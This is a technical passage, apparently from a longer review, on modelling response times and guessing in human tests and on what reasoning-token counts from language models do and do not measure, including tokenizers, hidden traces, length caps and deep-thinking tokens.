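An unusually slow answer can have several causes. A person may have become more cautious partway through the test, which makes answers slower and more accurate. Bolsinova and colleagues point out that such shifts produce positive residual dependence, meaning that slow answers are right more often. Tiredness, a lapse of concentration, or a gap in knowledge, such as a student having missed the lessons on fractions, should have the opposite effect, because each makes a person slower and less accurate.

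These causes can cancel out within the same test. A residual correlation of zero might mean that conditional independence holds, or that half the slow answers came from extra care and half from confusion. The statistics also can't show whether a person worked below their usual level on an item or the item was unusually hard for that person, although a teacher would want to know which.

People's pace can also change with an item's position in the test. The statistics students received their items in random order and could not go back, so Bacci and colleagues could include item position in their equations for accuracy and time. Each later position reduced expected log time by about 0.03, so an item in tenth place took about 24% less time than the same item in first place. Accuracy did not change detectably. Bacci and colleagues attribute the faster pace to time pressure or fatigue, but practice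 may have played a part, because haste alone should have led to more mistakes. They also tested whether fast and slow workers sped up by different amounts and found no sign of it.

Models with an effect of item position assume that pace changes smoothly. Other models let a person switch between ways of responding from one item to the next. They assign each answer to an unobserved class, and the classes differ in both time and accuracy. These models suit a test taker who works out some answers and recalls others. They also suit someone who stops trying, although researchers have developed more direct methods for detecting rapid guessing.

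### The diffusion model

All the models so far describe how time and accuracy vary together but don't explain how a person produces an answer. The main alternative, the diffusion model, starts from the decision process. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 for memory experiments in which people quickly decide whether they have seen a word before.

In the model, a person choosing between two answers accumulates noisy evidence. The running total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. It moves towards the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise pushes it towards either boundary. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer. The time this takes is the decision time, and the observed response time also includes reading the question and pressing a key.

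Drift is high when the person is able or the item is easy. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. A cautious person sets them far apart and so needs more evidence before answering, which takes longer but makes it less likely that noise will carry the total to the wrong side. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

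where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table applies these formulas to three invented people.

| Person | Drift (v) | Boundary separation (a) | Correct | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, ordinary caution | 1.5 | 2.00 | 95% | 0.60 |
| Less able, ordinary caution | 0.5 | 2.00 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Able, very cautious | 1.5 | 2.85 | 99% | 0.92 |

The less able person and the very cautious person are equally slow for different reasons, and an analyst can tell them apart by their accuracy. The analyst can also calculate a and v from accuracy and mean response time. For the less able person, 73% correct means that av is about 1. Given this, the mean time of 0.92 seconds implies that a is about four times v, so a = 2 and v = 0.5. In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the time spent on reading and key presses, which requires the spread of the response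 times as well as their mean.

The hierarchical model estimates ability at the pace each person chose, so it would give the very cautious person a higher ability than the able person with ordinary caution. In the diffusion model, these two people have the same drift and differ only in caution.

Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck adapted the diffusion model to tests in 2005. If drift is the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty, θ − b, the formula for accuracy becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). This is the ordinary logistic IRT model with boundary separation, a, as the discrimination parameter, so an item discriminates better when people answer it carefully.

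Even so, the simple diffusion model doesn't explain the residual dependence in the business exam. Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models for Accuracy*, note that it implies conditional independence, which the hierarchical model assumes. In the diffusion model, one person's right and wrong answers to the same item take equally long on average, because noise alone determines which boundary the total reaches. Psychologists can make the model produce slow errors by letting the drift vary between attempts, since attempts with low drift are both slower and less accurate. Letting the starting point vary produces quick errors, because the total sometimes begins close to the wrong boundary.

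Researchers usually apply the model to decisions that take no more than a second or two, during which a person plausibly does one thing at a steady rate. Someone solving an algebra problem, by contrast, reads it, picks a method, carries out the steps, and perhaps abandons the method and starts again. Each stage has its own speed and risk of error, so no single drift describes them all. A person who doesn't know the relevant theorem also has no steady flow of evidence. The model can still produce estimates from such data, but a wide "boundary" might reflect a long calculation instead of caution.

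### What to look for in a new kind of test taker

The correlation between ability and speed on one test is a poor guide to the correlation on another. An analyst with accuracy and time data from an unfamiliar population, such as schoolchildren in another country or a set of reasoning models, should first estimate the correlation on that test.

The analyst should then compare residual time with correctness one item at a time, and see whether the relation changes from easy items to hard ones. If slow answers are less often correct on easy items and more often correct on hard ones, as among the business students, a pooled figure could be misleadingly close to zero. Another useful check is whether slow answers discriminate less well. If they do, a scoring model should give them less weight, even on items where slow and quick answers are equally likely to be correct.

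Randomizing the order of the items lets the analyst detect changes of pace during the test. To separate caution from ability, the analyst should also vary the instructions or the time limit and measure how accuracy changes, particularly when the items take too long to answer for a diffusion model of response times to apply. Comparing trace length with correctness across many attempts at the same question would help show whether reasoning models follow any of these patterns.

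## Detecting guessing and low effort in human tests

Some of the Italian students who worked quickly and scored poorly may have found the mathematics too hard, while others may not have tried. A teacher would want to treat these problems differently, but scores alone don't distinguish them. Response times help because a student who picks an option after three seconds cannot have read a question that takes fifteen seconds to read. Psychometricians use "rapid guessing" for answering too quickly to have considered the item, and "solution behaviour" for a serious attempt, successful or not.

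People guess rapidly in important exams when time is running out, and in tests without consequences when they lack motivation. In 1997, Deborah Schnipke and David Scrams studied a high-stakes exam and found two peaks in the response times for items near the end (recounted in Zhang, Zhang and Lu, 2022, *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data*). They modelled the times on each item as a mixture of fast guesses and slower attempts to solve it. In one version, which *A heteroscedastic hidden Markov mixture model for responses and categorized response times* calls the common-guessing model, guesses have the same distribution of times on every item. This assumption makes sense because people who guess without reading a question shouldn't take longer when the question is longer.

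Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used the same idea in 2005 to measure a person's effort across a whole test. Their response-time effort index is the share of a person's answers that take at least as long as a threshold set for each item. If a student answers 6 of 40 items faster than the threshold, the index is 34/40, or 0.85. Researchers would often flag this student, because they treat values below 0.90 as a warning that a score may not reflect ability. A student who struggles with every item but meets the time threshold on each has an index of 1.

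The index depends heavily on the thresholds. With slightly lower thresholds, three of the student's six quick answers might no longer count as too quick. The index would then be 37/40, or 0.925, and nobody would flag the student.

### Where to put the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number of seconds for every item. Verbić and Tomić (2009), in *Test item response time and the response likelihood*, counted answers that took less than five seconds. Such a rule is easy to apply, but five seconds may be plenty for a vocabulary question and far too short for a page of text. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a common refinement, which sets the threshold at 10% of the average time on the item, up to ten seconds. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, a 10% rule gave thresholds between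 1.8 and 5.2 seconds, with a median of about three. Five seconds would have been too long for most of those items by that standard, though there is no reason why guessing should stop at exactly a tenth of the average time.

Analysts can instead look at a histogram of the times and put the threshold in the gap between the two peaks. The mixture log-normal method automates this by fitting two log-normal curves to the times and setting the threshold at the lowest point between their peaks. It gives no threshold when the data have only one visible peak.

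Another approach, the cumulative proportion method, uses accuracy to set the threshold. For each time t, the analyst calculates the share of correct answers among everyone who answered within t seconds. On a four-option item, this share should stay near 25% while the group contains only guessers, and rise as people who solved the item join it. The threshold is the last time at which the share is still at or below chance. For items so hard that the overall share is below chance, the rule is reversed. If the share never crosses the chance level, the method gives no threshold.

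Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, propose choosing the threshold that makes response time most informative about correctness. Their measure is mutual information:

I = H(correctness) − H(correctness, given fast or slow)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share p of answers is correct, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when correct and incorrect answers are equally common and 0 when all answers are correct or all are incorrect. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is correct from knowing whether its response time is above or below the threshold.

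Suppose 1,000 students answer a four-option item. One hundred guess within 8 seconds and are right 25% of the time. The other 900 work on the item and are right 65% of the time, regardless of how long they take. The table compares three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers within it | Correct within it | Correct after it | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 50 | 25% | 63% | 0.020 |
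| 8 seconds | 100 | 25% | 65% | 0.043 |
| 16 seconds | 250 | 49% | 65% | 0.014 |

A threshold of 4 seconds classifies half of the guessers as solvers, and one of 16 seconds classifies 150 solvers as guessers. These errors make the two groups' accuracy less informative, so the method uses a threshold of 8 seconds.

Holopainen and colleagues applied this method to 98 mathematics items that Finnish students took in PISA 2022. It gave a threshold for every item, while the cumulative proportion method gave one for 64 and the mixture method for 68. They also tried a version that uses which option a student chose instead of whether the answer was right, and another with two thresholds that divide the times into three groups. They picked three items to illustrate the strengths and weaknesses of each version. The table gives all times in seconds and shows the lower threshold for the two-threshold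 version.

| Item | Median time | Right or wrong | Chosen option | Two thresholds | Cumulative proportion | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 5 | 45 | 132 | none | 6 |
| B | 58 | 52 | 14 | 51 | 66 | 17 |
| C | 40 | 102 | 102 | 7 | 159 | none |

On each item, only one version of the new method gave a plausible threshold. The basic version would label nearly half of the students as guessers on item B and more than half on item C. The method always produces a threshold, but this is only partly an advantage, because the analyst still has to decide which threshold to believe and the method will presumably produce one even if nobody guessed.

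The mutual information method works badly when people who try the item are right about as often as people who guess. Correctness then gives little information about who guessed, and the most informative threshold may separate two other groups, such as quick, weaker students and slow, abler ones. In simulations by Holopainen and colleagues, the method came close to the lowest possible number of misclassifications on easy items. It did much worse when accuracy was only slightly above chance and abler people were slower. The mixture method also performed well in the roughly 78% of cases where it gave a threshold, but this was to be expected because the simulated times came from the log-normal distributions it assumes. An analyst might reasonably use the mixture method when the response times have two clear peaks, and mutual information on easy items when they don't.

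### Correcting the score

Wise and Christine DeMars introduced the effort-moderated model in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006). It uses an ordinary IRT model for answers slower than the threshold and a constant for faster ones. With F = 1 for a slow answer and F = 0 for a fast one, *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* gives the equation as

P(correct) = F × [c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))] + (1 − F) × 1/h

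Here h is the number of options, so a rapid guess on a four-option item has a 25% chance of being right. Ability, θ, doesn't appear in that part of the equation, so a rapid guess provides no evidence about it. In practice, analysts can treat rapid guesses as missing answers.

Suppose the student with 6 rapid answers got 1 of them right and 24 of the other 34. For simplicity, assume all 40 items have a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. The ability estimate is then the log of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Counting every answer gives ln(25/15), or 0.51, while dropping the rapid guesses gives ln(24/10), or 0.88. The correction raises the estimate by more than a third of a logit, the unit of this scale. It also leaves less data, so the standard error increases from 0.33 to 0.38. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* notes this loss of precision,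 which grows as people guess more.

The correction can overshoot. Perhaps the six items were all about fractions, and the student saw at a glance that they were too hard and guessed. If the student had tried each one and made no lucky guesses, they would have got 24 out of 40 right, for an estimate of ln(24/16), or 0.41. The uncorrected estimate of 0.51 is much closer to this than the corrected 0.88.

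Dropping the guesses is therefore safe only under an assumption about why people guess. *Treating Noneffortful Responses as Missing* argues that the effort-moderated model requires data to be missing at random, which is a weaker assumption than missing completely at random. The chance that a value is missing can depend on what the analyst observes, but not on the missing value itself. For example, students can guess more on late items without biasing the estimates if the analysis accounts for that pattern. The assumption fails if they guess selectively on items they would have got wrong. Response times alone won't show whether they did, although an analyst could check whether the guesses cluster on one topic.

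### Estimating who guessed

A sharp threshold treats an answer just below it as certainly a guess and an answer just above it as certainly not. Wang and Xu (2015), in *A mixture hierarchical model for response times and response accuracy*, avoid this by estimating the probability that each answer was a guess. They add a guessing state to van der Linden's hierarchical model. In the version that Zhang and colleagues present, η is 1 when a person guesses on an item and 0 when they try to solve it:

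P(correct) = (1 − η) × P_solve + η × g

ln T ~ Normal(β − τ, 1/α²) if η = 0

ln T ~ Normal(μ_g, σ_g²) if η = 1

P_solve comes from an ordinary IRT model with ability θ, and g is the chance that a guess on this item is correct. As in Schnipke and Scrams, guessing times have the same mean μ_g and variance σ_g² for all people and items. Each person has their own probability of guessing, π.

Nobody observes η, but the analyst can work out how likely a guess was from the answer and its time. If h(t) is the density of guessing times and f(t) is the density of this person's solving times on the item, then for a right answer

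P(guess) = π g h(t) / [π g h(t) + (1 − π) P_solve f(t)]

For a wrong answer, 1 − g replaces g and 1 − P_solve replaces P_solve.

The earlier test taker has a median time of 44 seconds (with α = 2) and a 69% chance of solving the item. Suppose this person guesses on 10% of items, that guesses are right 25% of the time, and that they take a median of 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time.

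| Time taken | Probability of a guess, if right | Probability of a guess, if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 seconds | 57% | 90% |
| 20 seconds | 0.3% | 2% |

At 10 seconds, the classification depends a good deal on whether the answer was right, which a time threshold would ignore. The model then weights each answer in the ability estimate according to the chance that it was a real attempt.

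Mixing guesses with real attempts also breaks the hierarchical model's assumption of conditional independence. Guesses lower the accuracy of the quick answers, so answering slowly can look beneficial even if it makes no difference to people who are trying. Wang and Xu found that their model recovered abilities and item parameters more accurately than one without a guessing state when the simulated data contained both behaviours. It also fitted data from a real high-stakes test better.

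A flexible model might fit better only because it has more parameters, or it might detect guessing where there is none. Zhang and colleagues checked this by simulating data with and without guessing and comparing the two models on measures that allow for complexity. The measures favoured the mixture model when there was guessing and the ordinary hierarchical model when there wasn't. This makes the approach more reassuring than one that always returns a threshold, but the test was easy because the simulated guesses had a median time of about 8 seconds, while typical solving times on most items were about a minute or longer.

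### Evidence that quick answers are guesses

If quick answers are guesses, they should be right about as often as chance predicts. Holopainen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this and more recent ones that found exceptions. In their Finnish data, the fastest students tended to choose the middle options over the first and last on two of the three items in the table, which may explain some of the exceptions. Such guesses are right more than 25% of the time when the correct answer is in the middle and less than 25% of the time when it is first or last. Accuracy could still average near chance over a test with well-balanced answer positions, but on a single item, a method that assumes 25% can put the threshold in the wrong place.

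People should also guess less when guessing gains them nothing. Verbić and Tomić gave 352 Serbian eighth-graders a physics test and awarded a quarter of a point for each item left blank, which is what a blind guess on a four-option item earns on average. Only 0.3% of responses took less than five seconds, compared with the 5% to 15% they cite from other low-stakes tests. They credit the scoring rule, which seems plausible. But they had no comparison group under ordinary scoring, the students knew they would receive their scores, and the other tests had different items.

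Wise and DeMars tested this correction, the effort-moderated model, on real and simulated data containing rapid guesses. It fitted better than an ordinary IRT model, estimated item parameters more accurately, and produced ability estimates that agreed better with other measures of proficiency. The agreement is especially useful evidence because a model can fit the answers well and still estimate ability poorly.

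Low response-time effort also correlates with low scores, but this is weaker evidence. Guessing lowers scores, but people may also guess because they find a test too hard.

### Fast experts and slow guessers

Experts can answer very quickly without guessing. *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* analyses a linguistics test on which people either knew the grammatical rule and could spot the error, or didn't know it and gained nothing from more time. Fast answers on such a test can come from memory. Setting a low time threshold for guessing avoids some misclassification of experts, because even an expert has to read the question. Accuracy over several items also helps distinguish experts from guessers. Someone guessing blindly on six four-option items has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of getting them all right.

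Slow disengagement is harder to detect. A student can look out of the window for a minute and then pick an option at random, and the recorded time will look like a minute of work. The simulation by Holopainen and colleagues, which takes most of its parameters from earlier research, gives disengaged answers a median time of 20 seconds and engaged answers to one of the shorter items a median of 26. Under these parameters, about 43% of disengaged answers take longer than the median engaged one. Any time threshold high enough to catch those would also label half of the serious attempts as guesses.

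*Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* found that several other indicators from the computer's logs did little to improve detection beyond response time alone. Nearly all disengaged answers may be rapid, in which case response time is enough to detect them. Or people may do too little on screen during a multiple-choice item for the logs to reveal slow disengagement. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so its result is not evidence that slow disengagement is rare.

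Some answers are partly guesses. A student who rules out two of four options and picks one of the others at random has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 25% for a blind guess. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* compares models of a reasoning test in which hard items can involve several rules. Someone who finds only some of the rules may work hard and still choose a wrong option. However, models in which people guessed at random fitted this test better than models in which partial knowledge informed the guess, so treating guesses as blind may be an acceptable simplification, at least on some tests.

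### Effort as a matter of degree

The two-state models also miss people who try for a while and then give up. Much, Mutak and colleagues (2026), in *Disengage When Returns Diminish*, propose a model in which people stop working on an item when they are no longer making enough progress. A person's information about the solution grows quickly at first and then levels off:

information after time t = m × (1 − exp(−rt))

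Here m is the most information the person could ever reach on the item, and r is how fast they approach it. The item requires an amount K. Progress slows down continually, and the person gives up when it falls below the slowest rate they will tolerate, q. Solving the equations for time gives

time to solve = −ln(1 − K/m) / r

time to give up = ln(rm/q) / r

If m is no greater than K, the person never solves the item. Otherwise, the person answers correctly if they reach the solution before giving up. Someone whose progress would be too slow from the start gives up immediately, so very low effort appears as one end of a continuous range. The table shows four invented people with r = 0.5 and K = 10, with times in minutes.

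| Person | m | q | Would solve after | Would give up after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 16 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | Right after 2.0 |
| Moderate, impatient | 11 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 | Wrong after 3.4 |
| Moderate, persistent | 11 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Right after 4.8 |
| Weak | 9 | 1.0 | Never | 3.0 | Wrong after 3.0 |

The impatient person could have solved the item with another minute and a half of work, while the weak person could not have solved it at all. Both give a wrong answer after about three minutes, so a rapid-guessing threshold would treat both as making a full effort. In a case like this, one response and its time cannot separate low ability from low persistence.

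In earlier models, people could also give up, but the timing was unrelated to their progress. Much and colleagues object that people don't usually stop while they are making progress. Their model fitted the accuracy and response times of individual items well in two real data sets, including cases where the relation between time and accuracy was nonlinear.

This model cannot yet replace the effort-moderated model. Much and colleagues fit it to each item separately, so they cannot separate a person's traits from the properties of the item or estimate an ability for the whole test. In the basic model, everyone who gives up also gets the item wrong, so there are no lucky guesses. To tell an impatient person from a weak one, a tester would probably have to change the incentives or ask for another attempt and see whether the extra effort produces a right answer.

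## What a reasoning-token count records

Methods for human tests use times in seconds, a unit that is the same for every test taker, but a reasoning token differs between models because they divide text differently. Some models also write far more words than others to do the same work. Providers often report the token count without showing the reasoning text.

### Tokenizers and writing style

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 comparison by the AI company Nous Research, gives averages of 3 to 3.4 characters per token for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model that averages 3 characters per token uses 13% more tokens for the same text than one that averages 3.4. This adds ln 1.13, or 0.12, to the log length of every trace, so in the hierarchical model the analyst would estimate a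 speed τ that is 0.12 too low.

Differences between tokenizers add only a small error compared with the other differences between models. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, 2026) ranked 25 models by correct answers per thousand tokens, then repeated the ranking using characters instead of tokens. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, and no model moved more than one place. Tokenizers could matter more if the ratio between their counts changes from item to item, as it might on items full of digits or in another language.

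Writing style affects the count much more. On a competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. gpt-oss-120b used fewer tokens because it wrote in clipped phrases, used little formatting and did less rechecking.

If the ratio between two models' token counts were constant, τ would absorb it. But Nous Research found that the Magistral models used up to 10 times as many tokens as the most token-efficient commercial models on trivial knowledge questions, and only about 3 times as many on mathematics. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.3 and 1.1, so no single speed describes both. The figures are rough, because the study used only five knowledge questions and six mathematics problems, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a model's speed is constant across a benchmark that mixes subjects.

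### What providers reveal

Most commercial developers hide the raw trace, partly so that competitors can't train on it. As of late 2026, OpenAI provides a token count and, on request, a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting gives access to the raw trace. Anthropic offers a summary written by a different model, but its newer models omit the summary by default. The company bills for the full reasoning, and its *Extended thinking* describes a field that shows how many of the billed tokens were used for reasoning.

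*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) lists Google's Gemini among the services that return summaries of their reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an evaluation from November, includes a thought-token count for a Gemini model, so evaluators can get the count. With open-weight models, they can read the whole trace and count the tokens themselves.

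When the trace is hidden, the evaluator has to trust the provider's count. *CoIn* (2025) proposes an audit that detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time in experiments, but it requires a trusted third party. Even an accurate count may not be the length of one trace. In OpenAI's "pro" mode, the total covers all the model work behind an answer. That work may include several separate attempts, so 40,000 tokens could mean one long trace or many short ones.

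### Counts that disagree with the text

Nous Research checked the counts by comparing the visible characters in each response with the tokens billed. Gemini models returned about one character per billed token, which suggests that Google had condensed the trace to about a third of its length. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3 characters per billed token, and their visible text did not grow with the number of tokens billed. The length of those summaries therefore gives almost no information about how long the models reasoned.

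The separate reasoning counts were also unreliable. Claude's count covered only the summary of its reasoning, a fault that Anthropic's newer field seems to fix. For some other models, the reasoning count was larger than the count for the whole completion, even though the completion should include both the reasoning and the answer.

Different accounting conventions may explain some of these impossible totals. In a forum post, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer lists 78 reasoning tokens and 21 completion tokens for one Gemini 2.5 Flash response. Reasoning tokens can outnumber completion tokens if Google counts the two separately. Through another Google interface, the same model returned no reasoning count, only 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens were presumably reasoning.

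When a count failed its checks and the trace was hidden, Nous Research estimated it from the answer:

reasoning tokens = completion tokens − answer characters / 3.1

For a completion of 5,000 tokens with a 620-character answer, the estimate is 4,800 reasoning tokens. If the answer had 2.5 characters per token, the true count would be 4,752, an error of 1%. For a completion of 250 tokens with the same answer, the estimate would be 50 and the true count 2. The method is therefore adequate for long traces but nearly useless for the short ones an analyst would examine for signs of guessing.

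Rounding would also affect short traces most. Developers have noticed that o3-mini's reasoning counts come in multiples of 64, and a response from OpenAI's larger o3 in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* has a count of 512, which is 8 × 64. That single count is weak evidence, since one number in 64 is a multiple of 64. If counts are rounded, the error hardly matters at 10,000 tokens, but a 70-token trace could be recorded as 64 or 128.

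A count of zero can mean either that the model did no reasoning or that its reasoning wasn't counted. Gemini 3.6 Flash used no thought tokens at its minimal setting in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Claude models can skip reasoning on simple requests. But users have also reported zero counts for gpt-oss-120b next to visible reasoning text, both on Google's hosting (*Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*) and on Groq's (*GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*). Genuine zeros are also a problem for an analysis that takes logarithms of the counts, because zero has no logarithm. Dropping them would remove mostly easy items, so the analyst needs a separate part of the statistical model for the chance that no reasoning takes place.

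### Seconds instead of tokens

Wall-clock time avoids the accounting problems but depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other customers are using it. A 5,000-token trace takes 100 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second, although the model does the same work.

The research group Epoch AI published average times per question from its own benchmark runs in 2025. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B took 195 seconds and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B took 23. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model took 36 seconds and the larger took 68. Neither is a reasoning model, and server speed is a more likely cause of the reversal than anything about the questions. Epoch AI warns that it ran the models on different dates and that providers change their speeds.

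Epoch AI also looked at the models whose accuracy no faster model matched or beat. Among these, halving the error rate went with 1.7 to 6.0 times the runtime, depending on the benchmark. The slower models in this group are more accurate by definition, so only the size of the factor is informative. The factor compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one model would improve by taking longer.

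### Traces that hit a cap

If an evaluator stops a trace at 16,000 tokens, the recorded length is 16,000, but the analyst knows only that the full trace would have been longer. Statisticians call this a censored observation. In the hierarchical model, a finished trace enters the calculation through the probability density at its length. A trace that hits a cap C should enter through the probability of exceeding the cap:

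P(length > C) = 1 − Φ(α(ln C − (β − τ)))

Treating the cap as the true length makes hard items look less demanding than they are. Suppose a model of average speed (τ = 0) attempts four items many times, with α = 2 and a cap of 16,000 tokens. The table shows the median length an analyst would infer from the average log length, first counting each cut trace as 16,000 tokens and then leaving them out.

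| True median | Traces cut off | Estimate, cap taken as length | Estimate, cut traces left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 8% | 7,900 | 7,400 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 13,100 | 10,700 |
| 32,000 | 92% | 15,700 | 12,700 |

The last item takes twice as many tokens as the third, a true difference in time intensity of 0.69. Treating the cap as the length of the cut traces shrinks this difference to 0.18. Leaving those traces out makes the estimates even lower. The censored calculation recovers the right values on average, but when 92% of traces hit the cap, it depends heavily on the assumption that log lengths follow a normal curve beyond the cap, where none were observed.

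The same error makes wordy models look faster than they are. Caps also distort accuracy. Kaiser and colleagues limited the question and response together to 32,768 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on 23% of puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 28%. Responses that ran out counted as failures, so Pro got 97% of its finished answers right but only 75% of all puzzles. Without a cap, its accuracy would probably lie between these figures, since the puzzles it finished were presumably the easier ones. Because the question counted toward the limit, the puzzles with the longest text also left the least room for reasoning.

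A cap on response length can go unnoticed. In the same study, a small model called MiMo-7B-RL averaged 2,048 tokens per response, with means of 2,045 for right answers and 2,048 for wrong ones. Kaiser and colleagues recorded none of these responses as cut off and attributed the model's 6% accuracy to poor reasoning. But 2,048 is a power of two and a common software limit, so a cap probably stopped nearly every response there. Many responses of identical length suggest a cap. OpenAI's API makes caps easier to detect by marking a response that hits the limit as "incomplete".

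Nous Research avoided the problem by choosing questions that models could finish within 30,000 tokens, which meant excluding harder ones. Many evaluators can't afford such a high limit. In the data for Xu and colleagues' Latency-Response Theory model, for example, responses were capped at 10,240 tokens.

### Length and the work an item requires

Even a complete and accurate count may be a poor measure of how much work the problem required. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that trace length is only tenuously connected to a problem's computational complexity, although it correlates with human response times on some tasks.

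To study this, an analyst needs a measure of work that doesn't come from the traces. Kaiser and colleagues used computer-generated puzzles that describe several people, update their attributes with statements such as "everyone wearing green socks listens to electronic music," and end with a question about one person. An ideal solver would check the conditions in every statement against that person and carry out the updates that apply. The number of checks and updates is the minimum workload, W, which averaged about 491 per puzzle.

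Dividing a response's tokens by W gives tokens per unit of work. Model averages ranged from 13.7 to 127.0, a ninefold spread that had little to do with model size. Models that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75%, but Gemini used 2.3 times as many tokens.

In the hierarchical model, ln W could serve as an item's time intensity, and the ninefold spread would be a range of 2.2 in speed. The fit would be rough, because every model used fewer tokens per unit of work on larger puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that models compress their reasoning as problems grow. A fixed amount of introductory text on every puzzle would have a similar effect.

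Most benchmarks have no such workload count. *Think Fast* (2026) instead measures an item's demand by the smallest token count among correct attempts. This leaves out false starts and repetition, since one short solution is enough to show that the item doesn't need more tokens. But the minimum can fall and never rise with more attempts, so a fair comparison requires the same number of attempts on each item. An item with no correct attempts can't be measured this way, and on a multiple-choice item, one short lucky guess can set the minimum.

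### Looping and engaged reasoning

A trace can be long because the model keeps producing new steps or because it repeats itself. Kaiser and colleagues separated these cases in 142,800 traces from 12 models with visible reasoning. They counted text as "signal" if it was close to a relevant detail of the puzzle and was neither repeated nor copied from the question. Text was repeated if a line or eight-word sequence recurred, and copied if it shared a twelve-word sequence with the question. Multiplying a model's signal share by its average trace length gives the average amount of signal per trace.

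| Model | Average tokens | Signal share | Signal tokens | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4,592 | 54% | 2,500 | 58% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 11,060 | 41% | 4,500 | 35% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 15,046 | 31% | 4,700 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14,690 | 5% | 700 | 19% |

The last two models write traces of nearly equal length, but the smaller one produces less than a sixth as much signal because its traces are mostly loops and copied text. EXAONE's traces are wordy but work on the puzzle, yet it solves fewer puzzles than the first model, so signal doesn't measure success either. The method doesn't check whether a step is correct, and it penalizes a model for rechecking its work in the same words. A simpler alternative is to measure how much a file-compression program can shrink the trace, since repetitive text compresses well. The two measures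 correlated at 0.64, and both ranked the same model last.

### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked for signs of effort inside the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Chen and colleagues compared each provisional prediction, p, with the final one, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

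D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, as before, and D is zero when the predictions are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where D falls to 0.5 or below. A token that settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model) is a deep-thinking token, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of these tokens in the response. Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while results after an equals sign tend to settle late.

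Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on GPQA Diamond and three sets of competition mathematics problems, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups, then did the same for the deep-thinking ratio. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.59 for length and 0.69 for the deep-thinking ratio. Length correlated positively with accuracy in only 3 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, all for gpt-oss-120b at low effort.

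The correlation between length and accuracy looks much stronger across five group averages than across individual responses. If accuracy fell steadily from 62% in the group with the shortest responses to 58% in the group with the longest, the correlation would be about −1 across groups but only −0.03 across individual responses. If each group mixes responses to different questions, length could look harmful just because harder questions get longer responses and more wrong answers.

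The ratio also measures the density of deep processing, not its amount. In one example, Chen and colleagues show a wrong response of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9% and a right one of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the right one about 710, so the wrong response involved more than five times as much deep processing in total.

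When Chen and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell while accuracy rose, perhaps because the model spread its work over more tokens. They caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings, which limits its use as a common scale for test takers. Evaluators also need a model's internal states to calculate the ratio, so they can't do so for commercial models that hide their traces.

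## Comparisons of token counts with human response times

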